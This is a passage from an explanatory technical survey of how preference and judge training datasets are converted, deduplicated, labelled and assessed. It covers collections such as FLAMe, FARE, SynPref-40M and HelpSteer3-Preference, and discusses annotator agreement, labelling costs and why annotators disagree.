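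Nobody compared the two versions for this record, so the label is correct only if the programmer fixed the bug, introduced no new one, and produced the behaviour users want. In the example, an error message might have been better than a 0. Some commits fix only one of several bugs, or mix a fix with unrelated changes. These conditions will often hold, since people rarely save a change they think is worse, but a commit is weaker evidence than running both programs against tests.

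Textual entailment is an older language-processing task in which an annotator reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Vu and colleagues recast MNLI, a large entailment dataset, as a test of attribution, meaning whether a source supports a claim. They treat the first sentence as the source and the second as the claim.

Suppose the source is "The library closed on 3 May for repairs to its roof."

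| Claim | Entailment label | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The library's roof needed repairs. | Implied | Yes |
| The repairs cost £40,000. | Neither | No |
| The library stayed open throughout May. | Contradicted | No |

A yes/no target gives the last two claims the same label, although an invented detail and a reversed fact are different mistakes. The conversion also assumes that judging a single sentence prepares a model to check a summary against a long article. Entailment annotators may accept an inference from everyday knowledge, while someone checking a summary may want the source to state the fact.

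### FARE's rubrics and correctness checks

Like Vu and colleagues, Xu and colleagues wrote evaluation rules by hand for each existing dataset, following the original annotation instructions if they could find them. Otherwise, they based the rules on the data. This second approach carries some risk because the annotators may have applied other criteria. For example, if annotators preferred long answers, adding a rule that the judge should ignore length does not remove that preference from their labels.

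A dataset built for another purpose needs a hand-written rubric. One of FARE's sources, SWERank, was built to train a search tool that finds the functions a programmer needs to change to resolve an issue. Xu and colleagues labelled its good matches "Correct" and its bad matches "Incorrect". Under their rubric, a function counts as relevant even if changing it would only partly solve the problem. Without that rule, a judge might take "Correct" to mean that the code works.

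FARE also converts preference pairs into correctness checks in subjects such as mathematics, where answers are objectively right or wrong. It labels the preferred solution correct and the rejected one incorrect. The preferred solution can also serve as a reference for checking another answer, so one pair provides training for several tasks.

This conversion adds information that the pair may not contain. A can be better than B when both are wrong, or when both are right and A is easier to follow. The conversion is safe if the people who made the pairs had checked the final answers, but much less safe if annotators chose the solution they liked. It doesn't work at all for pairs about poems or advice, which is presumably why Xu and colleagues restricted it to subjects with objective answers.

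Most published judgments have no written critique, but FARE's training targets include one before the verdict in 60% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter model and 40% for the 20-billion-parameter model. FLAMe asks for an explanation only in tasks where people had written one. For FARE, Xu and colleagues instead had the model in training write four critiques with verdicts for each example. They kept one whose verdict matched the label and dropped the example if none did. This method produces critiques without a stronger model to imitate. It also removes some wrongly labelled examples, along with correctly labelled ones that are too hard for the model.

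### Cleaning the pooled records

Once the records share a format, the curator can clean them together. For SynPref-40M, Liu and colleagues first removed any pair whose chosen or rejected response was empty. They then removed duplicates across all sources at once, and separately removed overlap with benchmarks.

Duplicates are common because people republish datasets in new versions. UltraFeedback-Binarized, for instance, is a version of UltraFeedback. If a curator downloads both and removes duplicates from each separately, any record that appears once in each will remain in both, and the model will train on it twice.

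Liu and colleagues treated two records as duplicates if they had the same preceding conversation, chosen response and rejected response. Matching on the prompt alone would delete distinct comparisons between responses to the same prompt. In a multitask collection, the match also needs to include the task's instructions and target. Otherwise the five HelpSteer records for one response would look like duplicates, because they share a prompt and response.

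An exact match on those three parts misses repeated comparisons when two sources rank the same responses in opposite orders, because the chosen and rejected responses swap places and both records stay in the data with opposite labels. It also misses records that differ only in spacing or capitalization. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) removes such formatting differences before comparing prompts from six datasets, two of them versions of UltraFeedback. About 9% of the 24,806 pairs set aside for a final check shared a prompt with the rest of the data. *RMGAP* (2026) groups prompts with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. This suits a benchmark, which needs varied questions, but could discard useful comparisons from training data.

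The last check is for personal data. Liu and colleagues had a language model read every prompt and both responses, extract anything that might identify a person, and score its sensitivity from 0 to 3. The model flagged about 0.07% of the collection. Nearly two-thirds of the flagged records scored 0, for minimal concern, and only 1,478 scored 3. People checked only samples of the flagged records, so the number of cases the model missed is unknown. Language models wrote much of the text in SynPref-40M, so a collection of real conversations or forum posts could contain far more personal information.

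Removing personal information seems to have little effect on how well reward models rank pairs. Liu and colleagues deleted it from pairs with scores of 2 or 3, or replaced it with neutral placeholders, and their reward models still ranked at least 99.4% of the pairs correctly.

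## What kinds of tasks and capabilities does a collection cover?

Once the records share one format, a curator can count what the collection contains. Vu and colleagues classify FLAMe's 5.3 million examples by the form of the verdict, which they call the task type, and by the capability the raters judged.

| Task type | Typical question | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Which response, A or B, is more helpful? | 38.8% |
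| Classification | Does the response follow the instructions, yes or no? | 34.9% |
| Pointwise | How coherent is the response, from 1 to 5? | 13.3% |
| Open-ended | Why is response A better than response B? | 13.0% |

The breakdown by capability below includes each capability's number of entries in FLAMe's list of training datasets. The example counts are calculated from the percentages and rounded.

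| Capability | Entries in the list | Share of examples | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General quality | 23 | 40.7% | 2.16 million |
| Factuality | 20 | 29.3% | 1.55 million |
| Safety | 4 | 10.3% | 550,000 |
| Coding | 4 | 9.8% | 520,000 |
| Instruction data | 3 | 6.7% | 360,000 |
| Mathematics | 1 | 3.2% | 170,000 |

The general quality category covers the helpfulness of chat replies, the fluency of summaries, the creativity of stories and how closely a response follows its instructions. Factuality mostly means attribution to a source. For safety, the judge learns to recognise harmless responses. For mathematics, it learns to pick the correct solution, and for coding, the working program, in languages including Python, Java and Rust.

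The instruction data consists of questions with good answers and no judgments, and the model learns to write the answer. One example is LIMA, a small set of human-written responses. Vu and colleagues added this data to preserve the model's general ability to follow instructions, which a judge needs to apply new criteria. It counts as open-ended because the target is free text, and it makes up about half of that task type. Written explanations and critiques are therefore closer to 6% of FLAMe than to 13%.

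Task format also varies with capability, which the separate percentages don't show. None of the 20 factuality entries uses the pairwise format, while all five mathematics and coding entries use only that format. FLAMe therefore trains a model to choose the better of two programs, but gives it no direct training in judging whether a single program works. The model may still be able to do this by combining what it learned from other tasks.

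### Datasets, tasks and examples

A dataset's share of a collection depends on whether you count datasets, tasks or examples. HelpSteer is one of the 55 entries in FLAMe's list (1.8%). Its five attributes make up at least five of the 102 tasks (4.9%), and its ratings make up a little over 3% of the examples.

The number of datasets roughly indicates how many separate groups of people supplied labels under separate guidelines. This matters because only another group's labels can counteract errors that one group's raters share. FLAMe has more safety examples than coding examples, but all the safety examples come from BeaverTails and Anthropic's data. If the workers on one of those projects shared a blind spot, it would affect a large part of the safety data. The collection is also slightly less varied than its list of 55 entries suggests. The list covers about 49 datasets, because BeaverTails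 and HH-RLHF appear three times each, and CommitPack and PRM800K twice.

The number of tasks measures how many different questions the model learns to answer. Vu and colleagues do not break their 102 tasks down by capability, so the published figures don't show how many concern factuality, for example.

The number of examples shows how much material a collection contains, but it depends partly on how the source data is converted into preference pairs. A maths problem with four correct and five incorrect solutions can yield 20 pairs without anyone checking anything new. The 170,000 maths examples all come from PRM800K, so their number is weak evidence that they cover a wide range of problems. The sampling rates used in training then change the proportions again.

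Exact counts for each dataset would require the data itself, but Google's *flame-collection*, the repository announced for it, held only a 30-byte README and a settings file in March 2025, six months after its creation.

### How many of the examples are human judgments?

Several entries on Vu and colleagues' list do not fit their description of all 5.3 million examples as human judgments, even though one of their rules was to use only labels from people.

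| Where the label comes from | Examples in FLAMe |
|---|---|
| People rated or compared model output | HH-RLHF, HelpSteer, SummEval |
| Forum users voted on other people's comments | SHP |
| People compared the meaning of two sentences | PAWS, QQP, MNLI |
| A program passed or failed its tests | Code Contests |
| A programmer replaced one version of the code with another | CommitPack |
| Someone told a model to write a false answer | Part of HaluEval |
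| There is no verdict | LIMA, TULU-2 |

Without the instruction data and the code, at most about 4.4 million examples can be human judgments. For code, a failed test is usually better evidence of a bug than a reader's opinion, though a program can pass its tests and still be wrong.

Seven of the 20 factuality entries are a less obvious fit. They are older language-processing datasets that compare sentences, five for whether two sentences have the same or a similar meaning and two for entailment. People labeled them, but they were not rating a model's answers. In PAWS, an annotator might decide whether "the dog chased the cat" means the same as "the cat chased the dog". The skill is relevant because a faithful summary must preserve who did what. But these datasets can be very large. MNLI, an entailment dataset, has about 390,000 training examples, which would be a quarter of FLAMe's factuality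 data if Vu and colleagues used all of them.

HaluEval conflicts more directly with the rule. It tests whether models can recognise hallucinations, which are statements that are invented or unsupported by the source. For most of the dataset, ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers on request, and they are labelled as hallucinations because that is what it was asked to write. People labelled a smaller part. FLAMe's list gives only the dataset's name, so the collection may include either part or both.

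### Three later collections

The 2025 collections differ from FLAMe in size, coverage and the kinds of judgment they contain. The figures below come from Wang and colleagues (HelpSteer3-Preference), Liu and colleagues (SynPref-40M) and Xu and colleagues (FARE).

| Collection | Size | Kinds of judgment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 comparisons | Pairwise | General 46.0%, code 21.9%, multilingual 19.9%, STEM 12.2% |
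| SynPref-40M | 40 million pairs | Pairwise | Information seeking 40.4%, coding 32.7%, advice 10.9%, maths 7.5%; over 95% English |
| FARE's training data | 2.5 million examples | Pairwise (33%), step-level, verification, single ratings | Centred on reasoning: maths, code, tool use and logic problems, with some chat and safety |

These percentages are hard to compare with FLAMe's or with one another because the categories measure different things. FLAMe's capabilities describe what the rater judged, while SynPref-40M's categories describe what the user wanted. If a user asks for a sorting function, both responses work, and the rater prefers the one with the clearer explanation, the pair would count as coding in SynPref-40M, even though the preference has little to do with whether the code is correct. Likewise, SynPref-40M's 40.4% for information seeking isn't directly comparable to FLAMe's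 29.3% for factuality, since a rater can choose between two answers to a factual question based on tone.

In HelpSteer3-Preference, the category also determined who judged the responses and slightly changed what counted as better. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the STEM portion, experience as software engineers for code, and fluency in the language for the multilingual portion. Wang and colleagues told the coding annotators to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style, and told the multilingual annotators to mark down replies in the wrong language.

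Language models assigned the categories in SynPref-40M, and people who checked 500 of the labels agreed with 96.2% of them. The models also classified 74.8% of the pairs as objective, meaning that one response is better on grounds most people would accept. Creative writing makes up only 4.1% of the collection and role playing 0.37%, although developers most need a reward model for open-ended writing. At 40 million pairs, 4.1% would still be about 1.6 million, or 40 times the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, but that count is less reassuring because models wrote so much of the material.

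### Verification, step-level and tool-use judgments

FARE differs from the other collections most clearly in the kinds of judgment it covers, because of how developers now use judges. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, the language model writes a solution and the training program has to determine whether it is right. Comparing two solutions can't settle this, because the better one may still be wrong. FLAMe's maths and coding data has this limitation because it is pairwise.

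If the answer is known, the simplest check is to compare the text of the model's answer with the answer key, but this would reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". A trained judge can recognise that the two are equal, a task that Xu and colleagues call reference-based verification. In reference-free verification, the judge has to decide whether the solution is correct without an answer key.

A verdict on the whole solution may also be too coarse for someone monitoring a model, who wants to know where its reasoning went wrong. FARE includes step-level judgments that identify the faulty steps, but only for mathematics, where it is comparatively easy to divide a solution into steps and check each one.

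Tool use became important once developers began building agents, which are language models that act through other software, for instance by searching the web or calling a booking system. Judging an agent means judging its proposed actions as well as its text.

Xu and colleagues first gathered 1.4 million examples from existing datasets. They found that verification was scarce, that most of the comparisons were about chat, and that the data lacked the newer, harder problems other developers were using for reinforcement learning. The team then made about 1.1 million more examples to fill these gaps.

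For questions with known answers, 12 language models wrote up to 20 responses to each question. Xu and colleagues marked each response correct or incorrect by checking it against the known answer. A correct response paired with an incorrect one becomes a pairwise example, and either alone becomes a verification example. For tool use, a program inserted errors into correct calls. For example, it might change `get_weather("Oslo", days=3)` to `get_weather("Oslo", days="three")`, which has text where the tool expects a number. The judge learns to reject the altered call.

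This approach produces labels cheaply and without disagreement between raters, but it works only where an answer key or a correct call already exists. Grading by the final answer also accepts solutions that reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Ordinary software could catch many of the inserted errors, such as a missing argument or broken syntax, without a judge. Choosing the wrong tool, or acting when the agent should have asked a question, is harder to detect. When2Call, another of FARE's sources, covers the choice between acting and asking, with examples that involve deciding whether to call a tool, answer directly, ask for more information or decline.

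The emphasis on reasoning also displaced other material. FARE's list of 24 sources has no category for factuality, which made up nearly 30% of FLAMe. FARE's safety data comes from BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, as FLAMe's did.

### Where coverage is thin

Most of the data in these collections is in English. Vu and colleagues warn that FLAMe's models, trained mainly on English, may judge other languages poorly. About 2.5% of SynPref-40M is in Chinese, and very little is in any other language besides English. HelpSteer3-Preference has a larger non-English share, but its multilingual portion has only 8,063 comparisons across 13 languages. About 2,400 of these are in Chinese and about 170 in Indonesian, with none in Arabic, Hindi or Swahili. Wang and colleagues roughly matched the language proportions in ShareGPT, so the mix reflects who used ChatGPT before April 2023 and chose to share their conversations.

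Long documents are also scarce. FLAMe's limit of 2,048 tokens rules out judging a summary of a book or a long legal contract. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 2,000 words of preceding conversation, but the average was 2,638 characters, or roughly 450 English words. Such data provides little training in finding a single paragraph in a hundred pages that contradicts a claim.

The main shortage in agent data is judgments of long sequences of actions. An inserted error spoils only one call, but an agent might run a hundred valid commands over an hour and still overwrite a file that its user wanted to keep. To judge that, a rater needs a record of the whole session and must know what the user had permitted. FLAMe has no category for such judgments, and the tool-use examples that Xu and colleagues describe concern individual calls.

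Gaps in whose preferences a collection represents are the hardest to measure. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, produced the human labels that guided the curation of SynPref-40M. They followed written criteria for each pair instead of their own taste, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences.

A larger pool of annotators only partly solves the problem. HelpSteer3-Preference drew on thousands of people in 77 countries and regions, but Wang and colleagues removed comparisons on which annotators still disagreed widely after outlying votes were discarded. They reasoned that these cases were too subjective or that someone had missed something important. This filtering makes the remaining labels more consistent, but it also removes some of the prompts on which people from different countries would be most likely to want different answers.

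## How reliable are the labels, and who should supply them?

Human labels vary greatly in quality. For *HelpSteer2*, researchers at NVIDIA trained the same 70-billion-parameter language model separately on four human-labelled datasets, then tested each reward model on RewardBench, where guessing would score about 50.

| Training data | RewardBench overall | RewardBench's hard chat comparisons |
|---|---|---|
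| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 59.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 54.6 |
| OpenAssistant | 79.1 | 59.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 80.3 |

At least three people rated each response in HelpSteer2, compared with one in the original HelpSteer. HelpSteer2's responses also came from stronger and more varied models, so better labelling may account for only part of the gain. Even so, a curator needs to know how people chose the labels, not just that people supplied them.

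### Three policies

The strictest policy is to accept only human labels. Vu and colleagues did this for FLAMe to keep out models' errors and biases, although they thought labels from models would be more consistent. Wang and colleagues add in their HelpSteer3-Preference paper that a dataset labelled by GPT-4 can be no more accurate than GPT-4, which picked the better response in only 86.0% of RewardBench's comparisons. GPT-4 also tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it.

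Wang and colleagues wanted specialists, and knew of no evidence comparing a language model acting as a specialist with a real one. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data in 2025, despite having the strongest models. This hiring is weaker support for their policy, because annotation covers much more than choosing between two responses.

Other developers let a strong model supply the labels. UltraFeedback and Nectar, both from 2023, contain judgments from GPT-4. Using a model this way is cheaper than paying people and easier to scale up, and Wang and colleagues accept that it improved on low-quality human labels. *HelpSteer2* lists a RewardBench score of 82.7 for a 34-billion-parameter reward model from Nectar's creators. That beat the 70-billion-parameter models trained on HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant, though not the one trained on HelpSteer2.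 RewardBench scores may be inflated for models trained on GPT-4's labels, because GPT-4 decided some of the test's correct answers.

A more direct comparison shows no clear winner between GPT-4 and human labels. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of several dozen popular datasets and averaged each model's scores on seven benchmarks. The model trained on UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4 labels, averaged 68.8, and the model trained on HelpSteer3, which has human labels, averaged 68.2. The HelpSteer3 model did slightly better on a test built from real people's votes (65.5 against 64.4), and the UltraFeedback model on a test of factual and mathematical correctness (61.8 against 59.6). The datasets also differ in size and in the responses they contain, so such small gaps could have causes other than who labelled the data.

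Liu and colleagues chose a third policy for SynPref-40M. People carefully label a small part of the data, and language models label the rest using the human labels as a guide. They aim to get most of the quality of human labels at close to the price of model labels.

### From five votes to one label

Three to five specialists independently judged each pair of responses in HelpSteer3-Preference and wrote a sentence or two to justify each verdict. They used a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) through −1 (Response 1 is slightly better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no 0 for a tie. Discussing an earlier dataset, Wang and colleagues explained that excluding ties prevents annotators from staying neutral and makes them look harder at small differences. A specialist could also mark both responses as invalid, which removed the pair from the dataset.

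Wang and colleagues kept only the three votes closest to one another. If those three were more than 2 points apart, they removed the pair. Otherwise they averaged the votes and rounded to the nearest whole number.

Suppose five specialists vote −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3. The three closest votes are 2, 2 and 3, which differ by at most 1 point, so the pair stays in the dataset. Their average is 2.33, which rounds to 2, so the published label is 2, meaning that Response 2 is better. Two of the five specialists preferred Response 1, but their votes have no effect on the label. The average of all five votes is 0.8, which would have rounded to 1, or "slightly better".

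On this scale, the filter for large disagreements can never remove a pair with five votes, because at least three of the votes must fall on the same side of zero, and votes on the same side are at most 2 points apart. It can only remove pairs with three or four votes, such as one with votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3, where the closest three span 4 points. A disputed pair may therefore stay in the dataset just because more people judged it.

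Dropping the outlying votes makes sense if they come from careless annotators, but sometimes the minority is right. In the example, the two people who preferred Response 1 may have noticed a false date in Response 2 that the other three missed.

A pair can be labeled 0 even if no annotator considered the responses equal. For example, votes of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0, so a two-to-one split over slight preferences counts as a tie. In HelpSteer2-Preference, which used nearly the same procedure, 22% of pairs were labeled 0 and were not used in training.

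### What an agreement of 0.89 measures

Wang and colleagues report that the specialists' votes in HelpSteer3-Preference have a weighted kappa of 0.890. Kappa measures how much better two raters agree than they would by chance:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average penalty for the actual votes}}{\text{average penalty expected by chance}}$$

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The weighted version used here penalizes disagreement by the square of the distance between two votes, so a gap twice as wide counts four times as much.

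The 0.890 describes the votes that survived the filtering. In the five-vote example, the calculation would include 2, 2 and 3 and leave out −2 and −1, so a pair that split the specialists three to two would count as near-perfect agreement. Filtering of this kind has to raise kappa, because it removes the votes and pairs that disagree most. Figures for HelpSteer2-Preference show by how much:

| Votes included | Weighted kappa |
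|---|---|
| All votes | 0.489 |
| Three closest votes, without pairs more than 2 points apart | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs labelled 0 | 0.878 |

The unfiltered figure is therefore a much better guide to how closely a new specialist's verdicts would match the existing ones. The filtered figure is still useful to someone training a model, because it describes the consistency of the training labels. But if it is higher than another dataset's unfiltered agreement, that doesn't show that the annotators were better.

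Some of the improvement in such figures comes from better annotation. For *HelpSteer2*, agreement on helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 as the team clarified its guidelines, reviewed each rating at least twice and removed annotators it did not trust. Selection also contributed to the rise, because when the first three annotators differed by more than 2 points, the team called in two more and kept the three ratings that agreed most. Removing the remaining disputed responses brought the figure to 0.791. Altogether, the team and its contractor discarded about half of the annotations they collected.

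### How SynPref-40M combines people and models

Liu and colleagues started with about 80,000 pairs from an existing preference dataset. For each pair, language models noted the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from a good response, and how to judge that pair. Human annotators used these notes to label the pairs. They had to check facts with a search engine and could also consult language models, but they could not leave the decision to a model.

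Verdicts checked by people are called gold labels, and those produced by models are called silver labels. The first stage of the process repeats the following steps eight times, building up roughly a million pairs:

1. Train a Bradley-Terry reward model on the silver pairs, and use the gold pairs to test it.
2. For gold pairs that the reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, find similar pairs in the pool of unchecked data.
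3. Have several language models label the new pairs, showing them up to eight similar gold pairs as examples.
4. Add the new labels to the silver set, and any new human labels to the gold set.

In the second step, a formula sets how many similar pairs to fetch for each gold pair. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the human verdict, the number is

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

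where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Suppose people preferred response A and the reward model gives A a probability of 0.7. Then 8 × 0.3 is 2.4, so the system fetches three similar pairs. It would fetch eight if the model had preferred B, and only one if the model had given A a probability of 0.95. Similarity depends on the conversation and on the notes about the pair, so a mistake on a disputed historical date should bring in more questions that require fact-checking.

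Each language model in the third step judges a pair several times, with the responses in random order. The system combines each model's judgments, then combines the results across models so that no single model's bias decides the label.

The second stage handles tens of millions of remaining pairs without human labelling. It uses the best reward model from the first stage and a "gold" reward model trained only on pairs that people had checked. If the best model disagrees with a pair's original label, language models judge the pair again, using gold examples as a guide. Other pairs need no new annotation. A pair is kept only if the gold model agrees with its original label and either the best model or the language models do too.

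About 26 million of the 40 million pairs passed the filtering. Liu and colleagues then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in pairs that had failed, assuming that many were mislabeled. Adding reversed pairs to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter reward model raised its average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

To check the filter, people judged random samples of the kept and reversed pairs without relying on its decision. Liu and colleagues repeated the check with other reward models as filters:

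| Reward models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older models together | 71% | 60% |
| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best first-stage model and gold model | 86% | 92% |

Most of the improvement here comes from the gold model, which supports the idea that a small set of carefully checked labels can improve a much larger one. But at 86% agreement, people would still reject the label on about one in seven of the kept pairs, or more than 3.6 million of the 26 million if the sample is representative.

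### How much do the human labels add?

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the process separately, starting from a reward model trained on the initial pairs. Adding data checked only by language models raised its average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, while adding data checked by people raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar gold examples raised the score 0.9 points above the result with their unaided labels, so guidance recovered some of the benefit of human checking without a person having to look at each pair.

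A longer experiment followed the data through all eight rounds of the first stage. The scores below are averages over several benchmarks.

| Data used | Start | After round 1 | After round 4 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by models alone, with reversed pairs | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
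| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, with reversed pairs | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Human-guided filtering beats models-only filtering by 4.8 points without reversed pairs and by 8.5 with them. Reversing the labels of failed pairs adds 4 points with human guidance and almost nothing without it. One would expect this if models alone often fail to tell wrong labels from right ones, because reversing a correct label creates an error. The comparison also favored the models-only version, which filtered the same pairs that the human-guided process had accumulated.

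The human labels in these experiments depended heavily on help from language models, however. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points, from 71.0 to 71.4. The gain was 1.1 points when they also saw the model-written notes, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines and language models. Each condition used a different subset of pairs, and the choice of subset alone could change a model's score by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain is therefore too small to be evidence of improvement, but the 3.2-point gain is well outside that range.

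This counts against the human-only policy, but it does not directly test the version Wang and colleagues used. Their annotators also worked without language models, but they could search the web, and those who judged scientific or coding questions had relevant qualifications. A language model can outperform an unaided generalist at judging a proof much more easily than it can outperform annotators like these.

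Liu and colleagues also measured how often different methods reproduced the gold labels:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the gold labels come from the researchers' own protocol. Annotators following it used model-written notes and language models, so a method that works the same way is likely to reach the same verdicts. In the table, an unaided person who disagrees with a gold label counts as wrong, though on a subjective question neither is necessarily wrong. The benchmark gains are better evidence because other researchers wrote the benchmarks, although many of the benchmark labels also came from models or automatic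 checks.

The choice of data also limits the findings. More than 99% of SynPref-40M's pairs contain model-written text, so the results provide little evidence about how to label human writing, such as the forum comments and human-written summaries in some older datasets. Liu and colleagues also prioritized objective pairs with little controversy and discarded pairs that an annotator could not decide on. Search engines and programs help most with clear-cut questions, so they would probably help less with judging a poem.

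Stronger models could narrow the gap between human-guided and unguided labelling. Liu and colleagues could not afford to run model-only curation at scale with the best reasoning models of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Even then, a judge combining all the language models from their labelling system did better on a test of correctness than their best reward model, which had trained on the human-guided labels (89.6 against 87.2). The judge did worse on a test of ordinary people's preferences (75.7 against 79.8). This suggests that human labels will remain useful for questions of taste after models can settle questions of fact unaided.

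More recent work applies the same division of labour to written critiques. A judge that has to choose A or B will be right half the time by guessing, so rewarding it only for correct verdicts can also reward bad reasoning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used 12,000 examples with human critiques to guide training on another 48,000 that had only a preference label. From the human critiques, a second model learned to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover, and a third learned to check whether the judge's critique covered them. The judge then earned extra reward, if its verdict was correct, in proportion to

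$$\frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

where $m$ is the number of points it covered correctly, $u$ the number it missed and $e$ the number it got wrong. With three points correct, one missed and one wrong, the value is 6/9, or about 0.67. A false statement costs more than an omission. Li and colleagues found improvements on all seven of their benchmarks, with two different base models.

### What each label costs

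Liu and colleagues paid an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 for each pair that a person labelled, and each took between ten seconds and five minutes. For planning purposes, they suggest the following prices:

| Kind of label | Assumed cost per pair | Cost of one million |
|---|---|---|
| Gold, checked by a person | $0.50 | $500,000 |
| Silver, from language models with gold examples | $0.05 | $50,000 |
| Second-stage filtering, mostly by reward models | $0.01 | $10,000 |

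Their annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the prices paid, these labels would cost between $8,000 and $84,000. Labelling all 40 million pairs by hand would cost about $20 million at $0.50 each and take the same team around 300 years.

These prices are too low to use when budgeting for specialists. If the five-minute pairs were the ones that cost $0.70, the rate was $8.40 an hour, which would not attract many experienced software engineers in the US. The researchers also labelled some pairs themselves without pay. A project that follows Wang and colleagues has to pay three to five specialists for each pair and discard some of their votes.

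Liu and colleagues' example of how to spend $50,000 goes over budget. It allots $25,000 to 50,000 gold labels and the other $25,000 to 500,000 silver labels plus second-stage filtering of several million pairs, but the silver labels alone would use up the second $25,000. The $50,000 would cover 50,000 gold labels, 300,000 silver labels and one million filtered pairs. The section on dataset size discusses how much a reward model gains from each extra million pairs.

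### When disagreement is information

Wang and colleagues, who filter their data, and Liu and colleagues, who prefer clear-cut pairs, both treat disagreement as a problem to remove. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that most disagreement reflects real differences between people. Zhilin Wang, a co-author, also led the work on the HelpSteer datasets, and the team had access to the individual votes behind HelpSteer2, including votes on pairs omitted from the published version. They also studied MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each.

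A pair counts as divided here if annotators chose different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. Without filtering, agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for the preferences implied by HelpSteer2's ratings.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the divided pairs and classified the reasons for the split, allowing more than one per pair. Apart from disputes over when and how a model should refuse a request, the reasons were as follows.

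| Reason | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response takes 356 words to go through the considerations and the other takes 53. Annotators can reasonably disagree about which response is better, and asking a fourth or fifth person would not reveal a correct answer.

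The classification is partly a matter of judgment, since the researchers inferred the reasons for disagreement themselves. When three of them independently labelled fresh examples, they agreed with a kappa of just under 0.6. Errors contributed to the disagreement in nearly a quarter of HelpSteer2's disputed pairs, so more careful checking would still settle many of them.

A standard reward model learns little about which pairs of responses people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined ratings. Its scores for the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they were divided, and 0.86 when most considered the pair tied. A language model trained on these scores would be pushed strongly towards one style of answer even where many users prefer another. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models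 that predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number, and these identified divided pairs considerably better.

Disagreement can also improve an ordinary reward model that outputs one number. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, used the level of agreement between annotators as a measure of how strong a preference is. If four out of four people prefer A to B, but only three out of four prefer C to D, the gap between the scores of A and B should be larger. Call the two gaps $s_1$ and $s_2$. For these two pairs, the loss is

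$$\text{loss} = -\ln\left(\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}\right)$$

The first fraction is high when the unanimous pair has the larger gap. The 1 in each fraction stands for a gap of zero ($e^0$) and pushes both gaps to be positive. The loss is 0.72 when the unanimous pair has a gap of 2 and the other pair has a gap of 1, and 1.53 when the gaps are swapped. The Bradley-Terry loss for the two pairs adds up to 0.44 either way, because it doesn't depend on how many people agreed.

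Kaufmann and colleagues trained on MultiPref and averaged the results of 30 runs. Using agreement between annotators as a measure of preference strength raised the score on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. It also matched the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using annotators' response times instead did not help. Using their own ratings of a preference as slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

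That last result seems to conflict with HelpSteer2-Preference, in which Wang and colleagues found a gain from giving stronger preferences more weight in the loss. But they measured strength by averaging three people's votes. A pair on which the three disagreed would usually get a lower average, so the weights already contained some information about agreement.

A curator reusing old judgments can measure how much people agreed at no extra labelling cost if the original study published each person's vote. Someone buying new labels would have to pay several people to judge each pair. In both cases, the cleaning has to preserve the disagreement. The five votes in the earlier example split three to two, which *ResponseRank* would treat as a weak preference. Once cleaning removes the two outlying votes, the pair looks unanimous.

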